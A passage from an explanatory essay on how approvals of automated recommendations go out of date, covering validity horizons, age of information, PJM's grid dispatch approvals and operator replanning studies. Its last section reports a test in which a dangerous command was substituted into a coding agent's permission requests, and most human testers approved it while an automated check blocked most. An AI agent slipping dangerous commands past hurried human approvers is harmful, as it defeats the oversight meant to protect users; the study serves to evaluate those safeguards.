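Changes also tend to come in clusters, which an average rate doesn't show. Suppose the quiet market's 12 changes an hour all fall within one six-minute burst. A three-minute review that starts at a random moment has an 85% chance of missing the burst entirely, whereas the model puts the chance of no change during a review at 55%. During the burst, changes average two a minute, so a review that falls wholly inside it has a 0.2% chance of containing none. If price movements also prompt the manufacturer to buy, more reviews will fall inside bursts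 than would by chance.

Cho and Garcia-Molina defended the assumption of random changes with data from 270 websites over more than four months. Li, Cline and Loguinov (2016), in *On Sample-Path Staleness in Lazy Data Replication*, identified three weaknesses in this evidence. The data missed some changes. They also combined many pages, and a combined stream of changes can look random even when the changes to each page do not. Finally, finding that the gaps between changes varied as they would in a Poisson process would not show that the changes were independent and came at a steady rate. Li and colleagues instead used the complete edit history of Wikipedia's article on George W. Bush, which had 44,296 edits in ten years, or about one every two hours. The gaps between edits varied far more than they would under the random model, and the rate of editing rose and fell with the time of day.

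For much of the range Li and colleagues examined, the random model's estimate of how often a copy would be out of date was off by more than 100%. The model predicted that keeping a copy out of date no more than 20% of the time would take 95 downloads a day, but eight were enough. They chose the most frequently edited article, so the error may be smaller for others. Their result suggests that e^(−λr) may be too low for a review at a random moment, though not for one in the middle of a burst of changes.

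Many changes do not affect an approval. Bhadane and colleagues built five cases in which 10 to 20 irrelevant events followed an approval that remained valid. When their software treated every change as relevant, it repeated its decision 74 times and needlessly cancelled five approvals. When it checked only the facts on which each approval depended, it did neither. Both versions found the same 15 expired approvals in the main set of cases. Identifying the relevant facts was easy in this test because the researchers had listed them themselves. If someone leaves a relevant fact off the list and that fact later changes, the software will keep an approval it should cancel.

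The list can cause unnecessary work even when it is correct. In one of the 15 cases without a failure, the amount of money changed but stayed within the approver's authority. The software held the action for a new decision, although the new amount was also acceptable. An estimate of λ for a real approval should therefore count only changes that would alter the decision, which are harder to count than changes in a number.

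### How far a whole ranking has moved

An approval of the whole ranking can go out of date even if the top supplier stays the same. The *Kendall tau distance* measures how much two rankings differ by counting the pairs of items that appear in a different order. Five suppliers make ten pairs, so the distance runs from 0 for identical rankings to 10 for a complete reversal. Kendall's tau converts this count to a scale from 1 (identical) to −1 (reversed).

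Suppose the ranking at 11:55 is B, D, A, C, E. If it is D, B, A, C, E by 11:58, only B and D have swapped, so the distance is 1 and tau is 0.8. If it is instead B, E, C, A, D, with B still on top and the other four reversed, six pairs have changed order, so the distance is 6 and tau is −0.2. The second change is much larger by this measure, but a reviewer who wants to place a single order would be more concerned about the first, because it changes the top recommendation.

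*Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025), which compares rankings for a different purpose, identifies this equal treatment of all ranks as a limitation of Kendall's tau. Another limitation is that both rankings must contain the same items, so the measure can't be used once a sixth supplier enters the market. The paper proposes using *rank-biased overlap* instead. This measure averages the share of items that two rankings have in common in their top one, top two, top three and so on, giving each successive share less weight. The result runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

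If each weight is half the one before and the average covers all five places, the overlap with the 11:55 ranking is about 0.48 when B and D swap, and 0.77 when B stays on top and the rest reverse. These values fit the reviewer's concern better. Somebody has to judge which positions matter and choose the weights accordingly before the number means much. Even then, a distance between rankings can show how much a market is changing but not whether a particular approval still holds. B and D may swap after a tiny price change, and B can stay first after a price rise that the reviewer would have refused.

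### Measuring expiry in five simulated systems

Shraga and colleagues measured how often approvals expire in five simulated systems that monitor and adjust themselves. In each simulation, a controller proposed adjustments, and a fixed rule determined whether each one was acceptable. In DeltaIoT, a network of connected devices, the rule was that the network must lose no more than 10% of its data packets. The researchers then rechecked the same adjustment against the rule, using the state of the system eight steps later.

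The verdict changed in 5.3% of cases in the steadiest system and 48.4% in the least steady. These figures include adjustments that went from unacceptable to acceptable, which are missed opportunities rather than dangerous approvals. The researchers therefore also calculated the share of initially correct approvals that had become wrong eight steps later. Without any check on age, this share was between 3.4% and 24.7%. With their method, which estimates a validity horizon for each approval and rejects those that are too old, it was between 0% and 1.8%.

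| Simulated system | What it adjusts | Expired approvals, no age check | Expired approvals, with validity horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaIoT | Links in a network of connected devices | 24.0% | 0% |
| SimTune | Settings of a simulator for cloud computing | 24.7% | 0% |
| mRUBiS | An online marketplace that repairs itself | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| Switch | The choice of image-recognition model as the load changes | 6.8% | 0% |
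| SimDex | The assignment of jobs to workers on a server | 3.4% | 0.6% |

A longer delay did not always change more verdicts. In mRUBiS, the share of changed verdicts rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight, but in DeltaIoT and SimTune it was already near 48% after one step and hardly changed after that. Similarly, in the model of two suppliers swapping places, when swaps are frequent, the chance of finding the other supplier on top quickly rises to about 50% and stays there. Shraga and colleagues mention frequent crossings of the threshold as a possible cause, though their data do not settle it. If that is the cause, halving the review time in such a system would barely reduce the share of changed verdicts unless the reviewer could finish within one step.

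### Estimating a validity horizon

The method of Shraga and colleagues uses one number that determines whether the action is acceptable, such as packet loss. It estimates how many steps that number would need to reach its threshold at its recent speed:

**validity horizon = distance to the threshold ÷ recent average change per step**

The average weights the latest change at 10% and the previous average at 90%. It ignores whether the number moved up or down. The method also caps the horizon, and sets a minimum for the average change so that a number that happens not to change does not get an unlimited horizon.

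Suppose an order from B is acceptable as long as B charges no more than £10.50. At 11:55 the price is £10, and it has recently moved by an average of 5p per re-ranking. The distance is 50p, so the horizon is ten re-rankings, or three minutes and 20 seconds. The approval is still valid when the reviewer gives it at 11:58, nine re-rankings after the observation, but it has expired by 11:59, when the order reaches B. If the price had instead reached £10 by jumping 30p at the latest re-ranking, the average would have risen to 7.5p. The horizon would then have been six full re-rankings, or two minutes, which is less than the review takes.

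The reasoning is sound if the price can never move by more than a known amount per step. But the method uses an average instead of that maximum, so a sudden jump can make its estimate wrong. B might charge £10 all morning and £11 a minute later. The estimate can also be too cautious. A price that alternates between £10 and £10.05 never gets near £10.50, but it has roughly the same horizon as one that rises by 5p every step.

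A fixed deadline, such as cancelling every approval after two minutes, would be simpler. Shraga and colleagues compared this approach with the validity horizon in DeltaIoT, using a reward score for the system's overall performance, where higher (less negative) is better. The fixed deadline scored −1200 and the validity horizon −960. A version based only on the distance to the threshold prevented all expired approvals, as the full method did, but scored −1050 because it was more conservative. A version based only on recent movement scored −965 but let through almost as many expired approvals as no check at all.

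The system without any age check also scored −960, even though 24% of its correct approvals expired. The validity horizon therefore removed the expired approvals without reducing the score, but the score doesn't show that they had done any harm. Shraga and colleagues report this comparison for only one of the five systems, DeltaIoT, and at only one delay. In the other four, some of the fall in expired approvals may come from approving less.

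There are further reasons not to apply the percentages to a purchasing department. All five systems are simulators, and eight steps may represent very different lengths of time in each. The researchers checked old adjustments against recorded later states and did not simulate what would have happened if the system had waited. They also used one set of parameters throughout. For purchasing, the most serious limit seems to be the reliance on a single number. A price has a measurable distance from its threshold, but a safety certificate is either valid or not, so a reviewer who approved B because of its certificate could not get a horizon from this formula.

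Shraga and colleagues also propose a *freshness contract*, which is more general than their formula and does not require it. Under this contract, every approval must be correct when given and still valid when used. Each approval would record the action, the facts checked, the time of the observation, a rule for when to cancel or recheck the approval, and a fallback. The record "B, £10, 1,000 units, on the facts of 11:55" already has the action, the facts and the time. The company would have to add, for example, that the approval lapses at 11:58:20 or as soon as B's certificate does, and decide what happens if it lapses. Shraga and colleagues point out that doing nothing is not automatically safe. A factory about to run out of components may be better off with a slightly overpriced order than with none.

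### Automated reviewers

Using an AI model as the reviewer shortens the review, but its approvals can still go out of date. If a system updates every quarter of a second and the model takes two seconds to respond, the system updates eight times during the review. That is nearly as many as the nine re-rankings that occur during the human reviewer's three minutes.

Shraga and colleagues also examined approvals given by four AI models: a small Qwen model, a small Llama model, Claude Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In DeltaIoT, between 11.5% and 36.8% of the adjustments that each model approved were unacceptable eight steps later. This part of the study did not separate errors from expiry, so those figures probably include some approvals that were wrong from the start. Current models are much more capable than these four and would presumably make fewer errors. But the approvals in the main experiment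 came from the rule, so they were correct by definition when given, and up to a quarter of them still expired.

### Plans that expire before they are ready

Sometimes a recommendation expires before anyone can begin to review it. In *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World*, Thomas, Shimony and colleagues (2026) tested software that finds a route across a map on which obstacles appear and disappear. They generated between 870 and 2,300 problems on each of three maps and compared how long each route took to find with how long it remained usable. The route remained usable for less time than the software took to find it in 0.6% of the problems on one map, and in 10.8% and 11.1% on the other two.

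The software typically needed only milliseconds, and it knew in advance when every obstacle would appear, so unexpected obstacles did not cause these failures. Thomas and colleagues chose settings that made the problems hard, and the percentages are not estimates for real robots. But the experiment also had no human reviewer, and a three-minute review would leave far fewer of the routes usable.

Starting again does not reliably solve the problem. Thomas and colleagues note that a robot that replans after every failure could stay at its starting point indefinitely. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) found that restarting an AI agent on a newer view of its screen can turn a success into a failure.

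Their alternative is to calculate the best plan for every possible starting time in advance. They describe a delivery robot that can take a 10-minute road or a 20-minute road, but a freight train blocks the shorter one from 3:20 to 3:40. The robot cannot leave until a chef finishes the meal, at a time nobody can predict. If the meal is ready before 3:20, the robot should take the short road. Between 3:20 and 3:30 it should take the long one, and from 3:30 it should wait for the train to pass. Once the meal is ready, the robot can look up the right plan in less than a microsecond. Preparing the plans is slow, however. Within half an hour, the software covered the next 100 seconds of starting times for between 60% and 96% of the problems, depending on the map.

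A reviewer's approval could play the same role as the chef's meal, since Thomas and colleagues list waiting for permission as one reason a starting time may be unknown. The approach requires knowing when the changes will come. If D has announced a discount from noon, the reviewer can check both suppliers at 11:55 and approve B for an order before noon and D for a later one. If D cuts its price without notice, the reviewer has no timetable from which to prepare the second plan.

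## Reviewing in batches and reviewing continuously

If D can cut its price without notice, the reviewer has to keep checking the market. The company can have the reviewer check saved rankings in batches or check each new ranking as it appears.

### The age of a batch approval

Suppose a batch review starts every 15 minutes. At 12:00 the software saves a snapshot of the ranking and the facts behind it, which the reviewer spends three minutes checking. The agent may then order from the approved supplier from 12:03 until 12:18, when the reviewer finishes checking the 12:15 snapshot and a new approval replaces the first. The snapshot behind the first approval is three minutes old when the approval takes effect and 18 minutes old when it ends, so its average age over that period is 10.5 minutes.

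In general, if T is the interval between reviews and r is the review time, the age in force climbs from r to r + T before the next approval arrives:

**average age = r + T/2**

A single reviewer can start a review at most once every three minutes, because T cannot be shorter than r. Back-to-back reviews give an average age of 4.5 minutes.

| Interval between reviews | Average age in force | Greatest age | Share of the reviewer's time |
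|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 6 minutes | 100% |
| 5 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 8 minutes | 60% |
| 15 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 18 minutes | 20% |
| 60 minutes | 33 minutes | 63 minutes | 5% |

Reviewing back to back instead of every 15 minutes takes five times as much of the reviewer's time and cuts the average age by a little more than half. Nine reviewers in rotation could start a review every 20 seconds, which would bring the average down to three minutes and ten seconds, close to the three-minute minimum.

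The formula assumes the agent can place orders at any time while an approval is in force. If the agent places only one order, immediately after the click, the age is three minutes regardless of the interval.

Whether 10.5 minutes is too old depends on what the reviewer approved. Under the random model of changes, the share of time when nothing relevant has changed since the snapshot is the average of e^(−λa) over all ages a from r to r + T. If the reviewer approved B as the best of five, that share in the quiet market is 17% with reviews every 15 minutes and 41% with back-to-back reviews. In the busy market it is under 2% even with back-to-back reviews, so no timetable one person could keep would help much. But if the reviewer approved B's own offer, and B changes it once an hour on average, the share is 84% with reviews every 15 minutes and 93% with back-to-back reviews, so a review every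 15 minutes may well be enough.

### The backlog in continuous review

When the agent produces 180 new rankings an hour and a reviewer can examine 20, the backlog in continuous review grows by 160 an hour. After an eight-hour shift it reaches 1,280 rankings, which would take the same reviewer another 64 hours to clear if the agent stopped producing new ones.

A reviewer who starts with the oldest ranking also falls further behind the market. After one hour, the next ranking in line dates from less than seven minutes into the shift. After eight hours, it dates from 53 minutes into the shift, so even an attentive reviewer is approving suppliers based on prices that are more than seven hours old.

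When requests arrive faster than the reviewer can handle them, the backlog grows without limit. Requests still have to wait when the average rate is just below capacity, because they arrive at irregular times and bunch up.

### Age of information

Engineers met this problem in sensor networks. A car must report its position often enough to keep other cars' information fresh, but if it reports too often, the reports wait in a queue and are old when they arrive. In *Real-Time Status: How Often Should One Update?*, Kaul, Yates and Gruteser (2012) studied the *age of information*, the time since the newest report received was generated. If the snapshot is the report and the reviewer is the queue's server, the age of information is the age of the snapshot behind the newest approval in force.

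They derived the average age for a simple queue with one server that handles requests oldest first. Requests arrive at random moments, and service times vary randomly around their average, following an exponential distribution. If r is the average review time and ρ is the share of the reviewer's capacity that the requests take up, then

**average age = r × (1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ))**

The first term is the review itself. The second is the average gap between requests, which is long when the company seldom asks. The third comes from waiting in the queue, and it grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. With an average review time of three minutes, the formula gives these ages:

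| Requests per hour | Share of capacity | Average age |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 33 minutes |
| 5 | 25% | 15 minutes |
| 10.6 | 53% | 10.5 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 16 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 31 minutes |
| 19.8 | 99% | 5 hours |

Approvals are freshest when requests take up about 53% of the reviewer's capacity, which leaves the reviewer idle almost half the time. If a manager sees the idle time and raises requests to 18 an hour, approvals will be three times as old.

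Back-to-back batch reviews do much better than this, with an average age of 4.5 minutes and a reviewer who is never idle. Part of the difference arises because the queue calculation assumes more variable review times. With the same variation, the average for back-to-back reviews rises to six minutes. The rest arises because requests made while the reviewer is busy get older in the queue, whereas a batch reviewer takes a new snapshot only when free to examine it. The software should therefore save a ranking for review only when somebody can start on it.

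Even then, when review times vary a lot, a short wait before the next snapshot can lower the average age. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2021) surveys work on this point. If one review finishes in ten seconds, the approval is still very fresh, and a second review started at once would examine almost the same facts.

### Which ranking to review first

A company that cannot have every ranking reviewed has to choose which ones the reviewer sees.

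| Review order | What the reviewer sees | What stays unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | Every ranking in turn, increasingly late | The current market |
| Newest first, discarding the rest | The latest ranking each time the reviewer is free | Eight rankings in nine, including brief changes between reviews |
| Random sample | A representative one in nine | Eight rankings in nine, some of which the agent may act on |

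Reviewing the newest ranking first and discarding older ones is best if each ranking replaces the one before. Nobody needs to approve the 12:01 ranking at 12:10 if no order depended on it. The average age is about 4.5 minutes, plus up to 20 seconds because the latest ranking may have been waiting that long. The reviewer could still miss something important, such as a data error that puts D at the top at an impossibly low price for one minute while the reviewer is busy.

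Reviewing the newest items first is much worse if the queue holds separate requests that each need an answer, such as insurance claims or changes to different files. New claims do not replace old ones, and a claim that arrives during a busy hour could wait indefinitely behind later arrivals. Reviewing the oldest claims first is fairer, but the insurer needs enough reviewers to keep up.

The reviewer could also drop an unfinished review whenever a newer ranking appears, but a person who needs a full three minutes and gets a new ranking every 20 seconds would never finish a review. The mathematical model gives a better result because it assumes that a review can end at any moment, however recently it began. Under that assumption, the average age is the review time plus the average gap between requests, so more frequent requests always lower it, and at 180 an hour it is three minutes and 20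 seconds.

Random sampling is suited to approving the ranking method rather than individual rankings. If 2% of rankings contain a serious mistake, a reviewer who examines 20 at random has a 33% chance of finding at least one, and one who examines 160 over a shift has a 96% chance. This is useful evidence about the method but poor protection for any single order, because eight in nine mistakes fall outside the sample.

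### When to ask for a new review

On the 15-minute timetable, the reviewer starts a review whether or not anything has happened. If D cuts its price at 12:01, the reviewer first sees this in the 12:15 snapshot, and the approval of B stays in force until 12:18. If nothing happens all morning, the reviewer checks B four times an hour for no benefit.

The software could instead trigger a review when something material changes. The reviewer would then hear of D's cut at 12:01 and could finish by 12:04. But if every change at the top of the ranking counts as material, an hour's changes take 36 minutes to review in the quiet market, which has 12, and three hours in the busy market, which has 60, so the reviewer is overloaded when the market is moving most.

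In *When Does a Human Replan?*, Shaikh and Goodrich consider a third trigger, departure from the person's intent. In their work on robot navigation, a person chooses a trade-off between goals such as speed and stealth. If the surroundings change and the robot's path no longer keeps to that trade-off, the robot needs a new path. In purchasing, the reviewer might accept B at £10 as long as no other qualified supplier is more than 3% cheaper. If D cuts its price to £9.80, it may take first place, but the approval of B stands. If D cuts it to £9.50, the software triggers a new review.

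This seems the best trigger for a fast-moving ranking, since it ignores most changes that would not alter the decision. The reviewer has more to do beforehand, because they have to put the intent into a form that software can check. The trigger also fails if the intent changes. For example, a machine breakdown might make next-day delivery worth almost any price, and no supplier's data would show that. The reviewer therefore needs a way to request a new ranking, and it would be sensible to set a maximum interval between reviews in case someone left an important fact off the list.

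### When nobody answers

Suppose the reviewer approves B at 12:03, goes to deal with an emergency and does not return for an hour. The company needs a rule for what the agent does at 13:00.

If the agent holds, it places no order until the reviewer returns. No unreviewed orders go out, but the factory may run short of components. If the agent keeps the last approved plan, it orders from B on facts that are an hour old. Someone has examined B, but the approval gets older the longer the reviewer is away. If the agent treats silence as consent, it uses current facts to order from whichever supplier ranks first at 13:00, but nobody has examined that choice.

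Treating silence as consent, like a veto period, moves the reviewer from in the loop to on the loop. The record should then show that the deadline passed without an answer, because an auditor who sees an approval will assume that somebody reviewed the recommendation.

The right rule depends mainly on the harm from doing nothing. Holding is sensible for an optional purchase but hardly possible on a power grid, where generators must match demand at every moment and have to follow some instruction until the next one arrives.

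### How PJM's dispatchers approve cases

PJM Interconnection operates the power grid and the wholesale electricity market in a large part of the eastern United States. Every few minutes, its software looks for the cheapest combination of generator outputs that will meet forecast demand about ten minutes ahead without overloading transmission lines. PJM calls each solution a *case*, and generators receive new instructions when a human dispatcher approves one.

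In 2019 the program ran every three minutes, and dispatchers could also run it at other times. *Five Minute Dispatch and Pricing* (Josyula, 2019), a presentation for the independent company that monitors PJM's market, explains that each run solved three cases, which differed in how dispatchers adjusted the demand forecast. One case might assume 500 megawatts less demand than forecast, and another 500 more. The dispatcher was therefore choosing between demand assumptions for the next ten minutes as well as checking the software.

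*Five Minute Dispatch and Pricing* (Baizman, 2019), PJM's own presentation at the same meeting, describes how dispatchers used their experience to judge whether the output made sense. They looked for unusually high or low values, data alarms and prices that did not fit the state of the grid, and checked that the right generators were moving in the right direction. The software took about 70 seconds to solve a case and 20 to display it. Baizman also gives 2.5 seconds "to approve", which is presumably the time for the click to register, not for the whole check.

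Monitoring Analytics (2021) published times from a reserve event on 6 July 2020 that give a better idea of how quickly dispatchers decided. Dispatchers approved nine cases in about 39 minutes. In seven of them, the software had finished its latest solution 24 to 86 seconds before the approval. If dispatchers were approving the latest solution in those seven cases, they had at most 86 seconds to examine it, well short of three minutes. One event is little evidence about ordinary days.

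According to Josyula's figures, the software solved 242,076 cases between January and May 2019, and dispatchers approved 62,252 of them, or 26%. Each run produced three alternatives, so dispatchers would have approved only 33% of cases even if they had approved one from every run. If they never approved two cases from the same run, they approved one from about 77% of runs. The average time between approvals was three and a half minutes, somewhat shorter than the five minutes that Baizman describes as typical.

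Dispatchers' choice of which cases to approve mattered most when the software predicted a shortage of reserves, the spare capacity that covers a sudden loss of supply. Shortages raise prices, so not approving such a case could affect what every generator earned. Josyula found that dispatchers approved 28 of the 2,341 cases that predicted a shortage, or 1.2%. These figures do not show whether the dispatchers were right. A case that assumes unusually high demand is more likely to show a shortage and also more likely to be wrong, which could explain much of the low approval rate.

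### Why prices and instructions did not match

A separate program calculated electricity prices every five minutes from the latest approved case. This caused two mismatches.

Dispatchers approved a case every three and a half minutes, but the pricing program ran every five, so at least 30% of approved cases could never set a price. The actual share was 38%. Generators had received instructions from these cases, but no price reflected them.

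The timing of the prices was also wrong. A case approved at about 11:50 set the output that generators had to reach by 12:00, but the pricing program applied that case's prices to the interval beginning at 11:50. A generator could therefore be paid the 12:00 price for what it produced ten minutes earlier. The two prices might be very different if demand was rising fast.

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had already tried to align payments with dispatch. Its 2016 rule, *Settlement Intervals and Shortage Pricing in Markets Operated by Regional Transmission Organizations*, required grid operators to settle payments over the same intervals as they dispatch power. In January 2020 FERC found that PJM's generators might be receiving prices that did not match their dispatch instructions. It suspended its work on another PJM pricing reform until PJM and its members had considered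 the problem.

PJM first ran the program less often, lengthening the interval between automatic runs from three minutes to four in February 2020 and to five in June. *Enhancements to PJM Dispatch and Pricing* (DeVita, 2020), PJM's filing to the regulator, includes a sworn statement about the change by Rebecca Carroll, PJM's director of dispatch. Carroll reported that the share of approved cases that set a price averaged 76% in the first half of the year and 90% after the June change. The second figure covers less than six weeks, but the improvement is what one would expect, because fewer runs gave dispatchers fewer chances to approve a second case before the next price calculation.

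### The 2020 reform and the federal order

The same filing proposed to correct the timing by having the pricing program use the approved case whose target time was the end of the interval being priced. For example, the case for 12:00 would set prices for 11:55 to 12:00. If dispatchers had approved no case for that target time, the program would use the most recently approved case with an earlier target time. This fallback is the second default above, keeping the last approved plan.

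The market monitor objected that the correction would make matters worse. Each case gave generators ten minutes to reach their targets, but a new instruction arrived after about five. For the rest of that time, a generator would be following the new instruction while earning the price for the old one. The monitor argued that a generator seeking the most profit would follow the price instead of its instructions, or follow each instruction five minutes late. By its count, prices matched the instructions in force 69.6% of the time under the old rule and would match them less than 10% of the time under the new one.

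PJM replied that the monitor was comparing the wrong intervals. An instruction sent at 11:50 for 12:00 should match the price at 12:00, and under the new rule it would. The monitor compared it with the price at 11:50.

PJM and the monitor disagreed about what an approved case covers. PJM held that the dispatcher had approved an output for 12:00, while the monitor held that the approval governed what the generator did from the moment the signal arrived until the next signal replaced it. Both descriptions are accurate, and they will differ for as long as each instruction sets a target ten minutes ahead but is replaced after five. The monitor's measure seems more relevant to a generator's operator deciding whether to follow an instruction, since the operator has to respond to whatever is on the screen.

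FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2020), issued on 13 October, accepted PJM's proposal, effective 15 October. The Commission called it "an incremental improvement" and found it consistent with the 2016 rule. It did not decide whether the monitor's preferred solution was better, because the law required it only to judge whether PJM's proposal was reasonable. It encouraged PJM to continue its longer-term reforms.

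### Automatic approval at a deadline

One of those reforms, proposed jointly by PJM and its market monitor in March 2020, aimed to have one case approved for each five-minute target (PJM, 2020). If no dispatcher had approved a case by a deadline, the software would approve one automatically.

*Recap and Dispatch Methodology* (Baizman and D'Antonio, October 2020) sets out the design. The deadline would be the start of the dispatch period, so the software would approve a case for 12:00 to 12:05 at 12:00. It would choose the scenario that the dispatcher had last approved. For example, if the dispatcher had last chosen the case with demand 500 megawatts below forecast, the software would approve the new case with the same type of adjustment. Dispatchers could switch off automatic approval if they saw bad data or a threat to reliability, and the previous case would then carry forward for pricing.

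If the dispatcher did not respond, the system therefore approved a case that nobody had examined, or, if automatic approval was off, kept basing prices on an examined case that used older data. Repeating the last scenario is a reasonable compromise, because it preserves the dispatcher's most recent judgment about demand. But the dispatcher judged only that demand would be lower than forecast, and did not see which generators the new case would move.

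Carroll's statement explains why PJM was cautious. Dispatchers must restore balance within 15 minutes of losing the largest single source of supply, and may have to respond at short notice to overloaded lines or trouble in neighbouring grids, so they need to be able to run and approve new cases without waiting for a scheduled run. She also cited a 2016 failure at another grid operator, where software sent invalid instructions to generators and dispatchers could not override them. The operator was left more than 3,200 megawatts short, and the grid's frequency fell from its normal 60 hertz to 59.83. Carroll concluded that more automation raises the risk that dispatchers lose track of the situation, and that they must be able to step in when the automation goes wrong.

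The market monitor did not consider automatic approval necessary. It thought the important step was giving generators five minutes instead of ten to reach each target, so that one instruction would end as the next began. The five-minute change went ahead. FERC accepted the longer-term changes on 18 August 2021 (PJM, 2021), and they took effect on 1 November.

It is less clear what happened to automatic approval. In January 2021, PJM (2021) still described approval as a manual decision at the dispatcher's discretion. In April, *5 Minute Dispatch and Pricing Review Long Term SCED Changes* (Baizman, 2021) described a "much more regimented" approval process in which dispatchers could still make exceptions. *Five Minute Dispatch* (Baizman, 2021) lists new manual sections on this process and its exceptions but does not mention automatic approval.

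The section on real-time dispatch in the market manual that PJM (2025) put into effect on 1 October 2025 also contains no rule for approving cases automatically. It does provide for automatic execution, meaning that the software solves new cases every five minutes without a request. Generators must follow the instructions once a case is approved. The later changes listed in PJM's *Executive Summary Manual Changes* (2026) for June, and in its document of the same title for October, do not affect that section. Such a detailed manual would be expected to include a rule for automatic approval if one existed, so PJM probably kept approval manual. But none of these documents records a decision to drop the proposal, so the question remains open.

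### The rule now in force

Under the 2025 manual, the program runs every five minutes, each time for a target eight to ten minutes ahead. Dispatchers can also run it on demand. They normally approve one case for each target time, though rarely they may approve a second if reliability requires it. They may approve none because of bad data, a software failure or an event such as a generator's sudden shutdown. Instructions and prices last five minutes or until dispatchers approve a new case. If they approve none for a target time, prices come from the most recent approved case before it.

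Similarly, if dispatchers approve no new case in the program that assigns some reserves for longer periods, the previous assignments continue into the next half-hour. But if PJM cannot produce dispatch rates for seven or more of the 12 five-minute intervals in an hour, the energy market counts as suspended under the manual, and other rules apply.

PJM has thus moved from approvals at the dispatcher's discretion to something close to batch review, with a material change as a second trigger. According to Shah (2024), in *Education*, each run now solves five cases in about a minute and a half, and dispatchers have about two minutes to review them. If r includes the software's run time, it is 3.5 minutes. With T at five minutes, the instructions in force are about six minutes old on average.

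Six-minute-old facts would often be out of date for the purchasing agent. PJM can tolerate them better because the software calculates each case for the conditions forecast for the target time, which accounts for most of the delay. The purchasing agent ranks suppliers on the facts at 11:55 and doesn't adjust the ranking for an order at 11:59. If it could forecast prices a few minutes ahead as well as PJM can forecast demand, the reviewer could approve a ranking for the time of the order.

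A forecast does not help when a generator fails without warning. The failure has to appear in the data, then in a new case, and a dispatcher has to approve that case before prices respond. Baizman put this delay at five to ten minutes or more, both before and after the 2021 changes.

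## How people review when recommendations come quickly

PJM's records show how quickly its dispatchers approved cases, but not how the pace affected their judgment. The MIT group behind OPS-USERS ran the most direct test of pace by varying how often the planner prompted an operator to look at a new plan.

### The MIT prompting experiments

In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) prompted operators to look at a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, although the planner could produce one in under a second. At each prompt, a button turned green and an alert sounded. Operators who pressed the button could accept the new plan, modify it or keep the old one. Each of the 31 operators ran three ten-minute missions, one at each interval, while also identifying targets, approving weapon launches and answering messages.

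Rapid replanning raised the operators' workload and lowered the performance of the whole system. Some of this replanning was the operators' own choice, since they could open the planner at any time. Those who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly had more work, and their vehicles achieved less.

*Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010) reports that the planner also frustrated about 35% of operators. One complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do". Only nine of the 31 operators followed the instruction to look at the plans when prompted. These nine changed about 30% of the plans and outperformed the rest. But the groups weren't randomly assigned, so the nine may have done better because they were more skilled. For example, they played more video games than average.

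The poor performance at 30 seconds may also have a cause unrelated to the operators' workload. In 2011, Cummings and colleagues compared the nine operators with one "perfectly obedient" operator, who accepted every plan, usually within half a second, and never added a search task. Even with this operator, the vehicles searched more ground when the interval between plans was longer. The vehicles search when they have nothing else to do, and frequent new plans probably left them less time for it. Replanning too often can therefore harm a search even when the operator isn't overloaded. The nine operators were busy only 44% of the time on average, and this didn't differ significantly between the intervals.

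In the same comparison, human judgment helped the nine find up to 50% more targets than the obedient operator, and over 20% more at every interval. They also covered up to 30% more ground, though this advantage disappeared at 120 seconds. They were not measurably better at tracking known targets or destroying hostile targets. The software was already good at both, and kept track of targets 79% to 99% of the time.

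The 50% figure is a best case because it leaves out the 22 operators who performed worse. The nine operators it includes could also change plans and send vehicles where they expected to find targets. A purchasing reviewer who can only accept or reject Supplier B has no comparable way to improve the result.

### When operators could set the pace

*Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) describes a follow-up in which 29 people had a dial to set the time between prompts. Missions again started with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, but operators could choose any interval from one second to six minutes, or turn the prompts off. They used the dial in 54 of the 87 trials (62%).

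| Starting interval | Operators who never changed it | Median of the operators' average settings | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 of 29 | 30 seconds | Fewest targets found, least time tracking them |
| 45 seconds | 13 of 29 | 45 seconds | Most hostile targets destroyed |
| 120 seconds | 8 of 29 | 93 seconds | More targets found and better tracking than at 30 seconds |

The starting value influenced what people chose. Many left the dial alone, and those who changed it often stayed near the original setting. Many reviewers will therefore keep whatever default interval a designer chooses, even if they are free to change it.

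Workload was about the same for all three starting intervals, both in the share of time operators were busy and in their own ratings. Clare and colleagues attribute this to the dial, because shorter fixed intervals had increased workload in the earlier experiment. That is plausible, but the experiments also differed in that everyone in the follow-up had practised with the system before, and its missions lasted 15 minutes instead of ten.

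Operators who started with a 30-second interval still had the worst search results, which is harder to explain. Operators opened the planner about equally often whichever interval they started with, and their average dial setting did not correlate with any measure of performance. Perhaps a prompt disrupts other work even when the operator ignores it, though the experiment did not test this. The measure of busy time would not include this disruption, because it counted tasks such as identifying a target or comparing plans but not monitoring.

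The best pace also depends on the goal. In an earlier write-up, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Maere, Clare and Cummings found that more replanning led the system to destroy more targets but track them less well.

These experiments measured the success of missions in which most plans were presumably reasonable. They did not include deliberately bad plans, so they can't show how often a hurried operator would approve one.

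### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic ran a test of this kind on Claude Code and described it in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), its announcement that an automated check would replace most of the agent's approval requests for many users.

An outside research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The software never ran the dangerous command, even if the tester approved it.

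The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them stopped, from which the remaining figures follow:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Check blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Check allowed** | 6 | 110 |

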